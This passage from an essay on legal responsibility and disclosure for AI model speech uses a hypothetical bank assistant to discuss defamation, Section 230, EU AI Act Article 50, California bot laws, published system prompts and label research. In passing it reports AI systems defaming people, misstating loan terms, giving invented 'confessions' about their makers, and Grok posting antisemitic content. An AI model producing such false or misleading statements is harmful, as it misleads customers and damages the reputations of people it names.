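Under the Munich court's reasoning, the builder could get an order against the bank without showing that anyone there knew about the accusation or intended it. The bank chose to offer the assistant, the accusation isn't on any website, and the builder has nobody else to sue for it. The argument is slightly weaker than it was against Google, because the bank controls its instructions to the assistant but not the model's algorithms. A court might hold the developer liable too, or accept that the bank had enough control because it could have kept Mira off the subject.

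In the United States, the bank could argue that Section 230 protects it because the accusation is information from another provider, the developer, whose model supplied the sentence. The developer couldn't make this argument. The builder would reply that the bank helped to create the answer by giving Mira its role and letting it answer questions about other people. If the bank won this argument, the builder would have to pursue a developer that has no record of the kitchen, the customer or the conversation.

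If Section 230 doesn't apply, the builder, as a private figure, has a fair chance of proving negligence. A loan assistant doesn't need to discuss anyone's criminal record. The bank could have told Mira to decline such questions, or had the software return a fixed refusal, the sort of alternative design the New York clinic had in mind. The line "Mira can make mistakes" would help the bank less than OpenAI's warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, because this customer believed the answer and acted on it.

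Suppose the builder is a well-known politician who owns a building firm. The first false answer would almost certainly not be enough for damages, because nobody at the bank knew about it. The politician then writes to the bank. An employee who manages Mira reads the letter, looks up the court records, finds no conviction and puts the letter in a drawer. Two days later, Mira repeats the accusation to another customer. The politician can now name an employee who was responsible for Mira, knew the accusation was false and left the assistant running. If the letter had stayed unopened in the post room, the politician would have good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence of malice.

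The bank could also have known from the start that the claim was false. If an employee had written into Mira's instructions that the politician was a convicted fraudster, knowing that he wasn't, the first answer would have been malicious, even though the model chose the words. The politician's lawyers would therefore ask for the instructions as well as the complaints, because a persona instruction records what a person wanted the assistant to say, which training data usually doesn't.

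The letter in the drawer doesn't prove what the developer knew, because the bank employee's knowledge doesn't count as the developer's. The bank also might not pass the complaint on. It could block the politician's name in Mira that afternoon while the same model kept repeating the accusation for other businesses. Anyone in the politician's position is better off writing to both companies and keeping copies.

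## What do labels and published instructions settle?

The politician can find the bank's address easily, because the bank's name is on the chat window. Finding the developer is harder, and a notice that Mira is an AI wouldn't help. Companies can disclose four separate things about an assistant's words: that the speaker is a machine, that a machine generated a given text, what instructions shaped the voice, and who is responsible for what the assistant says.

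A bank could make any of these disclosures without the others. Mira's customer can't learn from "You are chatting with an AI" who will refund the fee. A published copy of Mira's instructions would show that the bank asked for honesty, but not whether it will honour a wrong answer. "The bank stands behind every answer in this chat" would settle that, and would be just as useful if Mira were a clerk. Yet most laws on the subject require companies to disclose only that people are dealing with a machine or reading generated text.

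### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. For Mira, that is probably the bank, even though another company trained the model, because Article 50 applies to finished systems and doesn't explicitly cover the models inside them.

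The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission doesn't think it is enough to call the system an "assistant", mention AI in the terms and conditions, or announce that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where mistakes are riskier, such as in financial advice. Providers can skip the notice if the interaction is obviously with a machine. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding tool sold only to professional developers, and excludes helpdesk chatbots whose replies customers might take for a person's.

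The guidelines also require a provider whose service mixes written and generated words to disclose which outputs are AI-generated, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. It isn't enough that an employee could step in. Simple rule-based replies aren't AI under the Act, so a bot that only returned scripted lines would probably need no notice, however human it sounded. The bank could easily label Mira's fixed lines and generated answers separately. That would be harder with the Stanford bot's sentences, which a person began and a model finished.

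The Commission's guidelines call most clearly for disclosure of who answers for an AI's words in their discussion of AI agents, which make bookings, negotiate or buy things for someone. The Commission wants agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people can see who is accountable. In Goffman's terms, an agent would have to name its principal. This goes beyond Article 50, which only requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, so a court might not enforce it.

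Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, for example with a watermark, and to give people a way to check. The duty covers summarising someone's text but not correcting its grammar. Content that mixes human and generated material counts as generated, so a mark on a letter needn't show which paragraphs a person wrote. The Commission says marking focuses on how content came into being, "not on who created the content", so a mark can't identify an author. For privacy reasons, the Commission also doesn't want marking tools to process information about the creator.

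The marking duty applied immediately to systems launched on or after 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The extension didn't cover the notice that a chatbot is a machine, which older chatbots also had to give from August. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.)

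### Review and editorial responsibility

Another part of Article 50 links labels to accountability. Deployers, the Act's word for those who use an AI system under their own authority, must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of its report on a town council decision would have to label the summary, unless it has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

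The European Commission interprets both conditions strictly. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If someone uses AI to rewrite the text after the editor has signed it off, the exception no longer applies. The responsible person or company should also publish its identity and contact details where readers can easily find them.

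The exception follows the norm for speechwriting. An academic who only signs a drug company's article wouldn't qualify, because they accepted responsibility without doing the review. An anonymous website where a knowledgeable volunteer checks the articles wouldn't qualify either, because nobody there has accepted responsibility.

This trade is sensible for readers who mainly want to know whether they can rely on an article, but less so for readers who care how it was made, perhaps because they want to support human journalists. When a label is missing, these readers can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a person only reviewed it, or the publisher broke the law. The rule also lets a publisher label an article instead of checking its facts. If a labeled article accuses a local doctor of something, nobody may have checked the accusation, and telling readers that a machine wrote it doesn't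 help the doctor.

Editorial responsibility doesn't determine liability either. The Commission wants courts to read the term in line with EU media law, which defines it as effective control over what appears, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The doctor can therefore learn from the notice whom to write to, but whether that publisher owes compensation still depends on defamation law.

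Mira's answers fall outside this rule, because a text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission's examples of unpublished text include a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The rule therefore excludes most conversations with assistants, even though nobody reviews those replies before the customer reads them. Google's overview of the Munich publisher might also fall outside the rule if a court treated it as a reply to one person's search. The Munich judges nevertheless held Google directly responsible for the overview's content.

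### California's rules on bots and companions

California's bot law is much narrower than Article 50. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user intends to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication by doing so. The deception must also aim at a sale or a vote. A bank that expected Mira to get its loan terms right wouldn't break this law, even if it gave no notice that Mira was a bot.

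Anyone who clearly discloses a bot avoids liability only "under this section", so other laws still apply. A shop could clearly disclose its bot, have it lie about a warranty, and comply with the bot law while breaking the ordinary law on fraud.

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed amending the bot law, but a committee held her bill that August, according to the status note on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). In a statement quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, she asserts that people have a right to know "who—or what" they are interacting with online. People who see a notice that the speaker is a bot learn only the "what".

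The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a newer law, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must always tell this to users it knows are minors and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover Mira. It also excludes ordinary smart speakers, but Löhr's imagined Alexa 2.0, which keeps its owner company for a year, probably wouldn't qualify for that exclusion.

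On a service like Character.AI, the reminder is a fixed line that interrupts generated speech and can contradict it. The software might print that the character isn't human just after the character has insisted that it is. The reminder adds little for users who, as Mallory describes, are knowingly playing make-believe. It could matter more to a child who has started to believe the character, though the law doesn't forbid the character from contradicting the reminder in its next reply.

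The law also defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available, so the duties fall on the company, not the member of the public who wrote the description of a strict diet coach. The company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish details of it. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The company's other legal duties still apply, so showing a notice every three hours is no defence to a claim that the app was badly designed.

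California has since added rules about what chatbots do. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator will have to alert the parents, and companies could be liable for failing to act. Such an alert is much more useful to a parent than knowing that the chatbot is a machine.

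### What companies publish about the voice

Neither Article 50 nor California's bot and companion laws require a company to publish its persona instructions. The self-harm protocol comes closest to being an exception. Several developers publish some of their instructions anyway.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. Much of it concerns conflicts between instructions, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. A bank using an OpenAI model could give it a name and a cheerful manner, but couldn't override the rules that only OpenAI can change. Like Claude's constitution, the Model Spec states its developer's aims, which a model may not meet.

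System prompts are closer to the conversation. Anthropic began publishing those for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI followed in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication proved useful that July, when outsiders could read the prompt's new lines about political correctness and compare them with xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts.

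A published prompt can still be incomplete or out of date. A company can hardly publish instructions it doesn't know are running, such as the deprecated ones xAI blamed for those posts. The prompts for Anthropic's and xAI's own apps also don't show what instructions other businesses have written for the same models.

Those businesses usually keep their instructions private, sometimes for good reasons. A competitor could copy a carefully written persona, and a fraudster could look for gaps in the refund rules. But secrecy also hides instructions that customers would object to. Suppose the bank published "Always be straight with customers" but withheld "Don't mention fees unless the customer asks." The published line would be a real instruction, but on its own it would give a false picture of Mira. The bank could reasonably keep its fraud checks secret, but it has a much weaker case for hiding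 instructions about what to leave out when selling a loan.

### What readers do with a label

The evidence is mixed on whether labels help people decide how far to trust what they read. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

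Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It occurred whether the headlines were true or false, and even when people had written them, so the label made readers more suspicious without helping them to pick out errors. Altay and Gilardi found that readers were suspicious largely because they assumed AI had written the whole article with no human involved.

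The two results are compatible. A headline gives readers little to judge it by except its source, whereas a policy message contains arguments, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Mira's answer is more like a headline, since it gives a number and no reasons. But neither experiment tested a customer asking a question in the bank's own chat window, where the bank's name may well reassure the customer more than the word "AI" worries them.

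They also measured belief and sharing, but not blame. Character.AI users on Reddit mostly knew that a machine had produced the words, but they still disagreed about whom to blame.

People may treat a speaker as a person even when they know it is a machine. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, point to a long line of research in which people applied social norms to computers despite knowing they were dealing with machines. If that still holds for assistants, the effect of one notice at the start of a chat may be outweighed by the assistant's repeated, friendly use of "I".

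### Reading three kinds of sentence

A customer who has seen the notice, and perhaps the instructions, still has to interpret each reply. Published instructions are evidence of what a company wanted, but they don't show that an instruction produced a particular reply, and they can't change what the reply's words mean. How much a reply reveals about the company, the character and the world depends on the kind of sentence it is.

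"I'll always be straight with you" is a claim about the persona. If the bank has published an instruction telling Mira to be honest, in nearly those words, the customer can conclude that the bank wanted to present itself this way, and can fairly hold the bank to honest dealing. Without the instruction, that conclusion is weaker, because the developer's character training alone might have produced the sentence. As evidence about the character, the sentence mainly shows how Mira talks. A record of Mira's answers to a few hundred questions about fees would be far better evidence of whether Mira is honest. A customer who has only the promise should trust Mira's next sentence no more than if Mira hadn't made it.

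That next sentence, "Yes, you can cancel the loan within 30 days without a fee", is about the world, and the customer should ask what it is based on. If Mira quotes a clause and links to the customer's own agreement, the customer can check it in a minute. If Mira gives no source, its confident tone doesn't make up for that. The customer can infer that the bank chose to let Mira answer such questions, which is a reason to hold the bank to the answer. But the customer can't infer that anyone at the bank believes it. The error also reveals little about Mira's character, since a model playing a scrupulously honest clerk can still produce a wrong number.

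Suppose the bank had told Mira to "describe typical loan terms unless the customer's agreement is attached", and had published this instruction on a page that few customers read. Mira's sentence would still be about the customer's own loan, because the customer asked about that loan and "the loan" in the answer plainly means that one. The bank would be wrong to argue from the instruction that the sentence was only about typical loans. It would be different if the chat had shown a notice above the answer saying that it described typical loans, because the customer would have read the two together, as they would read a price with "from" or "excluding tax" next to it.

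The instructions would be more useful in a dispute over fault. They would show that somebody at the bank had foreseen that Mira might not have the agreement and had let it answer questions about fees anyway.

The customer should be most careful with a model's account of its makers' motives. If the customer, now angry, asks Mira why it lied, Mira might answer, "The bank trained me to hide fees so that more people would borrow." But the bank didn't train the model, and the question invited a confession, as Google says Starbuck's prompts did.

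A model can sometimes repeat the text of its instructions, so a statement like "My instructions tell me not to mention fees" could be accurate and is worth following up. The customer can open a new chat, ask a neutral question and see whether the same wording comes back, much as Richard Weiss did with Claude's character document. If it does, the customer has a good reason to ask the bank for the instructions, but not proof of what they contain. The model has no such record of *why* somebody wrote the instruction, unless the writer included the reason.

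Modest confessions call for the same caution as dramatic ones. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* quotes a passage that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generated when asked about the status of its own knowledge. The tool wrote that it had no mechanism for tracking the truth, that the conversation's tone had led it to describe itself critically, and that a different conversation would have produced the opposite description just as fluently. This passage came from the same kind of process as Mira's confession, though it sounds more credible because it is unflattering and technical. Readers have to check its claims against research on language models.

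### Should assistants stop saying "I"?

If readers keep mistaking persona language for evidence, companies could remove it. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* tests its seven rules for an impersonal voice. Claude Sonnet 4 received 30 programming tasks, each followed by a short follow-up message such as "OK." or a question about edge cases. It did each task 13 times with the rules as its system prompt and 13 times without a system prompt, for a total of 780 conversations. A program counted words and phrases that suggest a person, including "I", apologies, greetings and expressions of doubt.

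The count fell from 1,233 without the rules to 33 with them, and first-person pronouns fell from 735 to one. Average output per conversation fell from 528 words to 267. So a developer or operator can remove most of this language by asking, at least with this model and this kind of task. But the experiment didn't test whether the shorter answers were as correct and complete as the longer ones, or whether programmers who read them caught more mistakes.

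The argument for removing the language is that it implies things the system can't support. "I've fixed the bug" suggests that somebody has checked the repair, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the programmer to check it. An assistant that never used "I" couldn't promise to be honest, and a customer would be less likely to keep demanding an apology from it. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the language. Ferrario and colleagues note that human-like design can help a company keep users engaged while the users bear the harm.

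Their review of 22 studies also covers the case for keeping it. Some scholars argue that human-like assistants can support people's autonomy and well-being and include people who would otherwise stay away. For example, a first-time loan applicant who finds a formal interface intimidating might ask a friendly one the question they are embarrassed about. The review summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on average on users' social responses, such as trust and rapport. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. More trust is a benefit only if the assistant deserves it, and in some settings human-like cues have made angry customers angrier.

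Removing "I" could even make Mira's false answer more convincing. "Loans can be cancelled within 30 days without a fee" reads like a line from the bank's terms, while "I think you can cancel within 30 days" sounds like something to check. The seven rules allow for doubt but require it to be stated as a fact about the evidence, with a word like "unverified". A model that followed the rule against hedging but left out that word would make a guess look like official policy.

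A bank has more reason to remove its assistant's promises than its use of "I." "I can't find a cancellation period in your agreement" is useful, and the "I" is unlikely to mislead anyone. "I'll always be straight with you" tells the customer nothing about the loan and makes a promise that only the bank can keep. The bank could instruct Mira to leave out such promises and add its own in a fixed line under each answer: "If this answer about fees is wrong and you relied on it, the bank will refund you."
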